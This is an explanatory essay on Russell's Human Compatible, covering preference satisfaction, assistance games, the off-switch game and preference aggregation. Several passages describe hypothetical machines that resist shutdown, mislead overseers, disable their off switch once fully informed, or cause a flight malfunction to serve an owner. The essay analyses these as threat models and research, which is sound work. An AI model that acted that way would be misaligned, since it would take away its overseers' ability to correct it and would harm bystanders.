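# Preference satisfaction as the measure of human benefit in Stuart Russell's Human Compatible

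## What does Russell propose, and what does he mean by preferences?

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) is a book for general readers about how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves. Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that engineers should stop giving machines fixed goals and instead build them to satisfy human preferences, which the machines would first have to learn. He calls such machines beneficial, which assumes that getting what people prefer is good for them, or close enough to it. Economists have long relied on this assumption, though philosophers have long debated it.

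### The standard model and the three principles

According to Russell, researchers since the 1950s have called a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. They adapted this from an old idea about people, who act intelligently when their actions are likely to get them what they want. Machines have no objectives of their own, so people write down an objective and build a machine to optimize it. Russell calls this practice the standard model, and it extends well beyond AI. Control engineers minimize a cost function, statisticians minimize an expected loss, and economists design policies to maximize utility or welfare.

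Russell objects that people are bad at specifying objectives, and that their mistakes do more harm when the machine is capable. While machines were weak, an engineer who had put in the wrong objective could usually switch the machine off, correct it and try again. A more capable machine would have an incentive to prevent this, because it can't achieve its objective if it is off. It might also gather resources, or mislead the people in charge for long enough to finish. None of this requires malice or consciousness. In his *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah notes that Russell calls this error the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot about his food and his daughter.

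Russell's present-day example is the software that selects content on social media to maximize clicks. He argues that it can get more clicks by changing users than by learning what they like, since people with more extreme views click more predictably. The example is weaker than his general objection to fixed objectives, which does not depend on it. In a note, Russell concedes that a simple learning algorithm may not have this effect unless its operators also run experiments on users. He also infers the political damage without measuring it.

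In place of the standard model he proposes three principles, which he sets out in chapter 7:

1. "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences."
2. At the start, the machine does not know for certain what people prefer.
3. What the machine learns about preferences comes, in the end, from how people behave.

The principle about objectives gives the machine no interests of its own, so it would protect itself only as far as people found it useful or would mind losing it. The principle about uncertainty is meant to keep the machine responsive to people. A machine that is sure of its objective has no reason to heed someone shouting at it to stop, whereas for an unsure machine the shout is evidence that it has the objective wrong. The principle about behavior ties the word "preference" to something a machine can observe. Russell thinks a preference that made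 no difference to any choice, actual or hypothetical, would probably be meaningless. The machine would learn from behavior without copying it. If it watched an official take bribes to pay for his children's university, it would learn that he badly wants them educated and would look for other ways to help.

Russell addresses the principles to researchers and developers, not to machines as laws to obey, and he says that their likeness to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics is a coincidence. An engineer who typed the first principle into a machine as a command would be giving it one more objective, and would have to hope that the machine interpreted "human preferences" as intended. Russell wants the principles to shape the machine's design, as they do in the assistance games that he and his colleagues study, where a human and a machine share a payoff that only the human knows at the start.

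Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, later treats the standard model as an extreme special case of the new approach, suitable where people can state the relevant objectives completely and correctly. That condition holds for a chess program but not for a household robot.

### Preferences, not values

Many writers on AI safety talk about giving machines human "values". Russell avoids the word because it has two meanings. In ordinary speech, values are what people draw on to resolve moral dilemmas. In economics and AI, value means roughly the same as utility, a measure of how desirable something is, "from pizza to paradise". Russell intends only the technical meaning, so he uses "preferences", which he finds has fewer moral overtones. He also thinks it is a mistake to put values into machines, because getting them right is so hard and getting them wrong could be catastrophic.

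The machine would therefore learn to predict which life each person would prefer, instead of being programmed with a single moral code. In principle, this requires billions of models, one for each person on Earth. Russell considers this feasible because Facebook already kept more than two billion individual profiles when he wrote the book.

Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema* magazine, had argued that people share no single conception of the good life with which anyone could align a machine. Russell replies, in Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, that nobody he knows in the field believes in a universal set of values to install. He says a machine that maximized the sum of everyone's utilities would reflect communitarian preferences where it affected only communitarians and individualist ones where it affected only individualists. This is a good answer to the worry about imposing one way of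 life, but actions that affect both groups still require moral judgment. Russell grants that someone must then make trade-offs, and he adds that one person's right to life outweighs another's religious belief in killing. His machines still need a rule for settling such conflicts, even if they don't have to rank ways of life.

### What counts as a preference

Russell's term "preferences" is far broader than tastes and covers everything a person might care about, however far in the future. His test, which he introduces in chapter 2 and repeats beside the three principles, is to imagine watching two films. Each shows a future life you might lead and is detailed and broad enough to amount to a virtual experience. If you could then say which life you prefer, or that you do not mind which, you have a preference in his sense. Preferences can even concern the machine's part in events. Someone may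 want to reach a goal unaided and would rather fail than succeed with a robot's help, in which case the robot should normally hold back.

Russell acknowledges that the test is a thought experiment, since nobody can experience two complete futures before choosing between them. A person choosing between work as a librarian and work as a coal miner has only a brief description of each, and each description fits many possible lives, some more likely than others. The choice is therefore between two probability distributions over complete futures. This explains his later, more exact wording in *If We Succeed*, which describes human objectives as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures". A lottery here is any prospect that leads to various outcomes with various probabilities.

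Russell claims only that an adult has roughly consistent preferences over future lives. He adds that avoiding catastrophe requires less, because people need only recognize a catastrophic future when they see it in detail. A machine cannot satisfy circular preferences. For example, someone who prefers plain pizza to pineapple, sausage to plain, and pineapple to sausage will always want a different pizza from the one they have. But a robot can still act on the preferences that are consistent, such as a preference for any pizza over none.

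### From preferences to utilities

The idea of ranking lotteries comes from the study of gambling. Seventeenth-century mathematicians compared bets by their expected value, the average of the possible winnings weighted by probability. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli pointed out that this rule leads to odd choices when the sums are large. Russell's example is a choice between a certain $10,000,000 and a 1 percent chance of $1,000,000,100. The gamble's expected value is one dollar higher, but hardly anyone would take it. Bernoulli concluded that people weigh the utility of money, an internal quantity that grows more slowly than the amount of money.

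Utility is invisible, so a theorist has to infer it from choices. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when this is possible. In the usual modern statement, a person's preferences among lotteries must meet four conditions:

- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
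- **Continuity.** If the person prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good, to that person, as B for certain.
- **Independence.** Someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble that yields A with some probability, and C otherwise, to the same gamble with B in A's place.

Given these conditions, one can assign a number u(x) to every outcome x in such a way that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For a lottery L that yields outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formula is

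EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The numbers are fixed once a zero and a unit are chosen, as on a temperature scale. Multiplying them all by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to them all, doesn't change any preference.

Russell's classroom supplies an example. He asked his graduate students how likely a billion dollars would have to be before they gave up a certain ten million, and they answered around 50 percent. Let winning nothing have utility 0 and ten million dollars have utility 1. Since the students find the sure thing and the gamble equally good,

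1 = 0.5 × u($1 billion) + 0.5 × 0

and so u($1 billion) = 2. A hundred times the money has only twice the utility. The 1 percent gamble then has an expected utility of about 0.02, against 1 for the certain ten million, which accounts for people's refusing it. The same method works for whole lives, at least on paper. Give the best film utility 1 and the worst utility 0. If a person would exchange a librarian's life for an 80 percent chance of the best life and a 20 percent chance of the worst, but for no smaller chance of the best, then the librarian's life has utility 0.8.

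Real people may not meet the conditions. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question completeness in particular, because a person may hold values that can't be measured on a common scale. Russell does not defend the theory as a description of how people behave.

Russell introduces Bernoulli's utility as "the property of being useful or beneficial to a person", but von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility measures only how strongly someone prefers an outcome, for whatever reason. Russell points out that a person can rationally want a life of self-denial, wishing only to reduce the suffering of others. That person assigns a high utility to a hard life, but no theorem about choice can establish whether that life is good for them.

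### Three theories of welfare

Philosophers usually distinguish three kinds of theory about what makes a life go well for the person living it. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and the absence of pain do. Preference-satisfaction theorists hold that a person's welfare consists in getting what he or she prefers. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. In chapter 9, Russell instead treats the options as versions of utilitarianism, with Jeremy Bentham representing happiness and John Harsanyi representing preferences. The version nearest to the objective list is that of G. E. Moore, who wanted to maximize mental states of intrinsic worth, such as the contemplation of beauty.

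Russell mentions the film *The Matrix*, in which people live inside a computer simulation that they take for reality. Suppose that Ana could spend the rest of her life in such a simulation. She would have more pleasure there than outside and, as far as she could tell, close friends and a distinguished career. A hedonist concludes that entering would be good for her, whatever she thinks of the idea. A preference-satisfaction theorist says it depends on what Ana prefers when she knows the facts. An objective-list theorist can hold that entering would be bad for her even if she is eager to enter, because the friends do not exist and the achievements are empty.

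Ana's choice also complicates the two-films test. If the films showed only what she would experience, a film of the simulated life and a film of a real one could be identical. She can prefer one to the other only if the films also show which life is real. The "detail and breadth" in Russell's test must therefore include facts that the person living the life would never notice.

### Preference autonomy, and two separate claims

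Russell sides with Harsanyi, an economist who in 1977 defended a principle of preference autonomy. In deciding what is good or bad for someone, Harsanyi wrote, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". He did not mean every passing wish, since he accepted that short-term desires can contradict a person's "deeper preferences". Harsanyi combined this principle with his social aggregation theorem, which concerns choices for groups, to build a preference utilitarianism that Russell calls "roughly consistent" with his own first principle. Russell concludes that AI researchers should not decide what people ought to prefer.

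"Roughly" covers a real gap. Harsanyi's principle is about what is good for a person, and Russell's is about what engineers should build a machine to do. The difference yields two claims:

- **The design claim:** machines should aim at what people prefer.
- **The welfare claim:** getting what they prefer is what benefits people.

*Human Compatible* does not consistently distinguish satisfying people's preferences from improving their well-being. In chapter 1, Russell defines beneficial machines as those likely to achieve our objectives, which makes benefit a matter of preference. In chapter 7, having made human preferences the only objective, he warns against a machine that values its own survival because this would not align strictly with human "well-being". In chapter 8, he says that if people did not care what happened, "beneficial" would have no meaning. Yet in chapter 9, he divides a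 person's preferences into those about their own "intrinsic well-being" and those about the well-being of others. By that division, a machine could give Ana exactly what she prefers, for example by passing her savings to her brother, and leave her worse off.

Russell's main argument for the design claim rests on the likelihood that designers will make mistakes, so it does not need the welfare claim. An engineer who is a convinced hedonist could build a machine to maximize pleasure, but she may have defined pleasure badly, or hedonism may be false, and a capable machine would fully pursue the mistaken goal. Russell cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's description of a possible result, with everyone "in concrete coffins on heroin drips". Almost nobody who saw a film of that life would choose it, so a machine that aimed at people's preferences, and was unsure of them, would have a reason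 to avoid that outcome. The engineer can build such a machine to protect against her own errors and remain a hedonist. Someone who believes in an objective list of goods can also build one, in case the list is incomplete.

Russell also argues, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, that people are entitled to pursue their own objectives and machines are not. One can accept this without any view about welfare, just as a doctor can respect a patient's refusal of surgery while believing it will harm the patient. In the same essay he asks for technologies that respond to human values and needs, "whatever they are", a phrase that a hedonist could accept as readily as Harsanyi.

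Someone could also think that welfare consists in satisfied preferences without thinking that AI systems should aim to satisfy them, just as someone with that view of welfare can want judges to apply the law. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues divide the preference-based approach to AI into four theses, two about rational choice and two about what AI systems should do for one person or for many. They reject the two about what AI systems should do, and propose that each system follow norms suited to its social role, such as that of a good assistant. None of the four theses is about welfare, so a person could agree with them and keep the preference view of welfare.

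The argument from designers' errors gives an engineer reason to trust people's preferences over her own theory of what is good for them, but no reason to count satisfying those preferences as a benefit. For that, Russell needs Harsanyi's principle or another premise that supports the same conclusion.

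## How can a machine satisfy preferences it does not know?

A machine meant to satisfy people's preferences has to start work before it knows what they prefer. In his lecture slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell considers a robot that someone has asked for coffee. The request is evidence that the person values coffee more than the robot would otherwise have expected. The robot still knows little about the value of anything else in the house, but this does no harm if it leaves everything else as it was. Leaving things alone is usually safe because people have already arranged their surroundings roughly as they like them.

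### The assistance game

The general version of this idea is the assistance game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined it under the name in their title, and Russell was one of the four authors. A human and a robot act in the same surroundings. The game consists of:

- a set of states that the world can be in
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot
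- the probability of each next state, given the present state and what both players do
- a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state s, the two actions and a hidden parameter θ
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which gives later rewards less weight

The parameter θ stands for the human's preferences. The human knows θ from the start, while the robot has only a prior probability distribution over it. Both players earn the same reward, though the robot can't see how much. The robot observes what the human does and revises its probabilities for θ accordingly.

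Russell had earlier proposed inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm observes behavior and infers the reward that the behavior maximizes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in using it alone. First, a robot that observed people in the morning and adopted their goals would end up wanting coffee itself, when it should want them to have coffee. This is easily fixed by making the human's reward the robot's goal from the outset. Second, the method assumes that the human acts efficiently and alone, but someone who makes coffee efficiently teaches the robot poorly. A person who wants help will slow down, explain the steps and point out where the spare filters are, which would make no sense without a robot to teach.

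### Paperclips and staples

In Russell's favorite example, a human and a robot each make one move. A paperclip is worth θ dollars to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ dollars. The robot's prior for θ is uniform between 0 and 1. The true value is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. She can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees what she makes and then produces 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

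| Human makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 clips | $0.98 | 90 clips | $44.10 | $45.08 |
| 1 of each | $1.00 | 50 of each | $50.00 | $51.00 |
| 2 staples | $1.02 | 90 staples | $45.90 | $46.92 |

If she were alone, she would make two staples. With the robot watching, she does better to give up two cents and make one of each, which shows that she has no strong preference either way.

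One of each is the human's best choice for a range of values of θ. One of each, followed by 50 of each from the robot, is worth $51 whatever θ is. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ) dollars, which is less than $51 when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. Similarly, two clips followed by 90 more are worth less than $51 when θ is below 51/92, or about 0.554. A robot that works this out and sees the human choose one of each will conclude that θ lies between those limits and averages 0.5. At that average, 50 of each are worth $50 and 90 of one kind only $45, so the robot makes 50 of each, as the human hoped. Neither the human nor the robot could gain by changing strategy alone.

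All this depends on the human thinking about the robot. If she makes two staples out of habit, the robot will make 90 more and she will be $4.08 worse off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. The robot estimated preferences better from demonstrations designed to teach than from demonstrations that only maximized reward. But an algorithm played the human's part, so the experiment did not test whether people teach well.

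### Why an uncertain machine would let people switch it off

*The Off-Switch Game*, by the same four authors (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), applies this reasoning to the fear that a capable machine would resist being turned off. The robot is considering an action whose utility to the human is U, which she knows and the robot does not. It can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or wait and let her decide.

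If she is rational, she will let the robot proceed when U is positive and switch it off when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of whichever is larger, U or 0. Acting at once is worth the average of U, and switching off is worth nothing. Since the larger of U and 0 is never below either of them, its average can't be below the better of the other two options:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

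Waiting for a person's approval is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that U, the action's utility to that person, could be either positive or negative. In chapter 8 of *Human Compatible*, a robot called Robbie considers booking Harriet into an expensive hotel and thinks that U is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Acting at once is worth 10 on average. If Robbie waits, there is a 60 percent chance that Harriet will approve, and the average utility in those cases is 30, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

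Robbie's only objective is to satisfy Harriet's preferences. He defers to her decision only because it is good evidence about those preferences, so his reason to defer weakens when her decisions become less reliable or when he has less to learn from them.

Suppose Harriet makes the wrong decision some fraction of the time, however much is at stake. With Robbie's original beliefs, waiting is the best option until she errs about 31 percent of the time. If he is surer, and believes that U lies between −5 and 25, the average is still 10, but he should stop waiting once she errs more than about 4 percent of the time. If he is certain that U is 10, any chance that she will mistakenly refuse is a reason to go ahead without her.

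Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a more realistic model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. They think ignoring the human is sometimes right. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to several other models of imperfect rationality. In all of them, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty is not always enough.

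Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that knew nothing about Harriet's preferences could not pick out a hotel worth proposing. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

### What happens when the machine has finished learning

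In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only by waiting for the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide for itself. Some AI safety researchers have developed this into a general objection, called the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that defers because people know more about their preferences than it does has a reason to learn all it can from them, and once it has done so, it has no further reason to defer.

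The objection applies even if the machine remains unsure. As Russell notes in *If We Succeed*, uncertainty about an objective affects behavior only if more evidence can arrive. Otherwise the machine can average over the possible objectives and maximize the result. This is still the standard model, with an averaged objective instead of one specified by an engineer.

Russell offers a partial answer, which is to guard against false certainty. The machine's prior should give some probability to whatever people's true preferences turn out to be, and the machine should be able to add considerations that its designers left out. If its model of Harriet includes price and comfort but not her dislike of flying, no amount of observation will correct the model, and the machine may become very confident in the wrong conclusion.

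This still gives a machine with complete and accurate knowledge no reason to defer. Russell could reply that such a machine would not need correcting, and that it would know if Harriet preferred to make the final decision herself. But her wish for control would be one preference among many, and the machine could override it whenever the others outweighed it. Harriet also could not easily tell whether a machine's certainty was justified, since it would act without asking either way.

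### Separating preferences from mistakes

The discussion so far has assumed that the human knows her own preferences and mostly acts on them. Russell's counterexample, in chapter 9, is Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016. In a game he lost, at least one of his moves eliminated any chance of winning. A machine that assumed he was perfectly rational would conclude that he wanted to lose. To avoid this mistake, Russell argues, machines need to know how people think, including their limited foresight and their habit of working through nested plans instead of considering every possible action.

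Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a machine can't infer a person's preferences from behavior alone. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behavior, with all the person's skill and bias. A machine can observe only the behavior. Suppose it knew every move Lee would make in every position. Those moves would be consistent with Lee wanting to win and sometimes making mistakes, but equally with his wanting to lose and being extraordinarily bad at it, or wanting nothing and following a routine. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce the one from the other. More observation can't help, because in this example the machine already knows every move Lee would make.

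Scientists who face many explanations for the same data usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation, and they find that preferring the simplest doesn't solve the problem of inferring preferences from behavior. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes hardly any extra code, so "wants to lose, and is bad at it" is about as simple as "wants to win, and is good at it". The explanation that Lee wants nothing is simpler than the sensible one, because the sensible one needs an accurate list of human biases, which is long. Program length depends on the programming language. They argue that these conclusions hold in any reasonable language, but don't claim to have proved them for every one.

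They conclude that a machine needs assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, which they call normative assumptions, and that no observation can supply these. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and agree that Lee wanted to win. Asking him would not avoid the problem, because his answer is more behavior, and it is evidence of what he wanted only if he is sincere and knows his own mind. Psychology doesn't avoid it either, because a psychologist who calls a choice a mistake has already assumed something about what the person wanted. Russell's third principle, that information about preferences comes from behavior, is therefore not enough. Someone also has to decide what counts as a mistake, and that decision partly determines which preferences the machine infers.

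### Building an assistant

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the human is rational. But the games researchers solved afterward still had fewer than 20 possible goals.

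*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell co-wrote, uses a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. It takes place in Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. A human and an assistant build a house together, but only the human can see the plan. Both earn a point for every block that either of them correctly places or removes, and both lose a point for every error. A standard learning method failed because most early guesses were wrong, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. The paper's own method, also called AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next. A search procedure adapted from the chess and Go program AlphaZero then uses those estimates to try out sequences of moves.

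Sixteen people each built a house under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human assistant, and with a program trained to imitate one. They rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 out of 5, the human at 4.0, and the imitation program at 1.7. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. AssistanceZero could also learn from corrections. When a player removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

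To train the assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated humans. Those that pursued the goal almost optimally predicted real players poorly and produced the worst assistants. The best combined planning with imitation of recorded play. This supports Russell's point about Lee Sedol, but the experimenters could compare what the players wanted with what they did because they had given them the plans. Outside the game, neither a household robot nor anyone else would have such a plan.

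In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi, Russell and colleagues (2026) study a human and an assistant who play many rounds while the human's preferences vary. Their algorithms run efficiently and, over time, earn on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problem that most theorists believe are different are the same. In their model, the assistant learns after each round how much reward the pair received, which in practice would require people to report accurately how satisfied they were.

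Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, find a class of games in which a single move can reveal the human's goal. They also show what can go wrong without teaching. A human and a robot are building one of two shapes. For shape A, the next block must go at the side. For shape B, it can go at the side or on top. Suppose the human wants A, the robot gives A a probability of 0.3, and she puts a block at the side. A robot using plain inverse reinforcement learning interprets her move as if she were working alone. It raises the probability of A to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 0.46, and goes on to build B. She could not have stopped it with a different move, because a block on top would have confirmed its belief in B. A robot in an assistance game expects her to communicate, so it reasons that she would have put the block on top if she wanted B, and it builds A.

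### How far today's chatbots follow the principles

Companies have trained chatbots largely by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate a model's answers and training favors the kinds they rate highly. This resembles Russell's third principle, because the ratings are human behavior, but it departs from the other two. The training target is the rating, so an answer that the rater wrongly thinks is helpful scores as well as one that helps. Laidlaw and colleagues add that scoring one answer at a time discourages a model from asking what the user meant, though a machine unsure of its objective ought to ask. They suggest training chatbots on long conversations in which a second language model plays a user with a hidden task and a third judges whether the assistant completed it. The judge would be harder to fool, but its description of the task would still be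 a stand-in for what a real person wants.

The behavior companies say they want is closer to Russell's proposal than this training method is. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on using conversations, memories and other context as evidence of what people intend and prefer. Instructions thus become part of the evidence about what someone wants, much like the request for coffee.

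The Spec also limits what a model may do with its conclusions. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat a predicted change of mind as the user's actual decision. It must also support correction and shutdown. In an assistance game, a machine does so only while it expects to learn from people's decisions. OpenAI requires this support unconditionally, so the requirement would still formally apply to a model that had nothing left to learn.

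OpenAI differs most from Russell on the objective itself. It writes in *our approach to the model spec* that benefiting humanity is the company's aim and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Its models are meant to follow a chain of command that runs from the company through developers to users. OpenAI reasons that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, the company would be judging moral questions for everyone. Russell's machine has no chain of command and needs a rule for weighing people's preferences when they conflict.

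## Whose preferences count, and how are they weighed against each other?

One simple rule is that a machine should serve only its owner. In chapter 9 of *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines that Harriet has forgotten her twentieth-anniversary dinner and agreed to meet the secretary-general the same evening. Her robot Robbie solves the problem by causing a computer malfunction that delays the secretary-general's plane. Robbie would not do this if Harriet cared about other people, because she would not want it done, but he is indifferent to them if she is.

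Laws would not be enough to restrain Harriet's robot, Robbie. If Harriet were liable for whatever Robbie did, the way dog owners are liable for bites, Russell expects that Robbie would learn to delay planes without getting caught. Much of what he might do is also legal, such as cutting in line at every checkout, or walking past someone having a heart attack because Harriet's ice cream was melting. People seldom exploit such gaps in the law, partly out of decency and partly because they don't find them, but robots would find them faster than legislators could close them.

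Suppose instead that Robbie counts everyone equally. Harriet comes home hungry, having worked through lunch, and asks for dinner. Robbie tells her that people in Somalia need him more, and leaves. Nobody would buy such a robot, so nobody would build one, and people in Somalia would get no help either. Russell calls this the Somalia problem. He suggests that Robbie should have some special loyalty to Harriet, perhaps related to what she paid, or that society should compensate her when it wants Robbie's help. Someone who counts everyone equally could accept a little loyalty, since without it there would be no helpful robots. But if loyalty rises with price, the people who can pay most will get most of the help.

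### Harsanyi's theorem

The main argument for adding up people's utilities is the social aggregation theorem, which Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns an agent, such as a government or a robot, that chooses on behalf of a fixed group of n people who agree on how likely each outcome is. Harsanyi assumed that:

- each person's preferences among lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so that a utility function Uᵢ represents them
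- the agent's preferences among lotteries meet the same conditions
- whenever everyone in the group is indifferent between two lotteries, the agent is indifferent too

It follows that the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

for some fixed weights a₁ to aₙ. If the agent also prefers whatever everyone prefers, none of the weights needs to be negative.

The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* points out that a machine that chose in any other way could pick an option everyone thinks is worse. Suppose a machine adds Alice's and Bob's utilities and then, to favor equality, subtracts the difference between them. It can give each of them a utility of 4, or toss a coin that gives one of them 10 and the other 0. The sure thing scores 8, while either result of the toss scores 10 − 10 = 0, so the machine chooses the sure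 thing. Yet Alice and Bob would both prefer the toss, because it gives each of them an expected utility of 5.

A defender of equality can answer that the toss is certain to leave someone with nothing, and that Alice and Bob agree to it only because neither knows who that will be. A reader's comment on the same post challenges the assumption that the agent should maximize expected utility. In its example, one person wants the universe turned into paperclips, another wants it turned into staples, and each has a 30 percent chance of succeeding if they fight. A machine that left neither worse off than fighting would have to prefer tossing a coin to choosing either outcome. An expected utility maximizer can't have that preference, because a lottery is never worth more than its best possible result. Anyone who thinks the coin toss is fairer has to give up Harsanyi's second condition.

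The theorem also does not specify the weights. A robot that gave Harriet a weight of 1,000 and everyone else a weight of 1 would meet all of its conditions. Harsanyi had to argue for equal weights separately, on the grounds that an impersonal agent should choose as if it had the same chance of being any member of the group.

### Do the numbers measure welfare?

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had not shown that his utilities, which represent how people rank gambles, also measure how well their lives go. Suppose we could measure well-being directly, and Alice and Bob are both cautious enough to be indifferent between a life with well-being 25 and an even chance of 100 or 0. The square root of well-being fits this choice, since √25 and half of √100 are both 5. If it fits all their other choices too, it is their utility function. A machine that maximizes the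 sum of their utilities must choose between giving them 36 each and giving Alice 100 and Bob 0. It chooses the equal split, because the utilities add up to 12 there and only 10 in the unequal one. But total well-being is 72 in the equal split and 100 in the unequal one, so a utilitarian who maximized well-being would give Alice 100 and Bob 0.

A preference-satisfaction theorist might reply that there is no well-being apart from preferences, so the utilities leave nothing out. On this view, Alice's preferences tell us which of two lives is better for her, but not by how much, and we need to know how much to add her well-being to other people's. Harsanyi's defenders must therefore also claim that people's attitudes to risk reveal how much better one life is than another.

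Weighing everyone's preferences equally also requires measuring their utility on the same scale. In 1871 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another and nobody could ever find out. Kenneth Arrow, who founded modern social choice theory, held that comparing utilities between people has no meaning. In Russell's example, Alice may value a pinprick at −1 and a lollipop at +1, or she may value them at −1,000 and +1,000. Either way she will give up one lollipop to avoid one pinprick, so her choices do not reveal which scale is right, which is a problem for machines that must learn about preferences from behavior.

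Russell proposes several ways to compare the strength of different people's preferences. A machine could assume that everyone has the same scale, such as one that sets immediate death at 0 and the happiest possible life at 1. It could compare people's brain activity when they eat lollipops. Or it could use something that everyone has in similar amounts, such as time, and ask how many extra minutes in an airport lounge a pinprick is worth to each person. Russell suspects that people's scales differ, but not by very large factors, and that machines could start with broad estimates and improve them.

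This is plausible for people with similar brains, and it makes Jevons's factor of a thousand unlikely. But smaller differences can still decide a case. If a treatment is worth 3 to Alice and 2 to Bob, each on their own scale, Bob should get it if one of his units is worth two of hers. Each remedy also involves a moral choice. Five minutes matter more to someone with little time left, and we can use brain activity to measure welfare only after deciding which activity counts.

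Robert Nozick's utility monster is a person who gets far more pleasure from everything than anyone else does. Even with a perfect common scale for comparing people's utilities, a machine that maximized their sum would take resources from everyone else and give them to the monster. Russell doubts that we can dismiss the monster as imaginary, because humans are utility monsters compared with rats. Harsanyi's theorem allows unequal weights, so a small weight could cancel the monster's advantage, but the argument for equal weights rules that out.

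The theorem also assumes a fixed population, so a machine cannot use it to decide whether a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than a small and very happy one. Russell thinks philosophers are still missing some basic axioms here and need to find them before machines make choices that affect how many people will exist.

### When people disagree about the facts

In one of Russell's examples, Robbie is looking after two children. Alice wants to go to the movies and is sure it will rain, while Bob wants to go to the beach and is sure it will be sunny. Robbie can please both by promising the movies if it rains and the beach if it doesn't.

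Suppose Alice thinks the chance of rain is 0.9 and Bob thinks it is 0.1. Whatever the weather, each child gets a utility of 1 from the outing he or she wants and 0 from the other. If Robbie tosses a coin, each expects a utility of 0.5. Under his promise to choose Alice's outing if it rains and Bob's if it is sunny, each expects 0.9, because each is 90 percent confident of getting the outing he or she wants. But if Robbie gives each child's utility a fixed weight, he has no reason to look at the weather, since it doesn't affect how much either child enjoys either outing. He will choose the outing preferred by the child with the greater weight.

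Critch and Russell (2017) prove in *Servant of Many Masters* that giving people's preferences fixed weights can be worse for everyone. In their example, Alice and Bob disagree about the color of a cake, and each is 90% sure of being right. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No fixed weights can let both of them expect that much, and an equal split gives each only 20.

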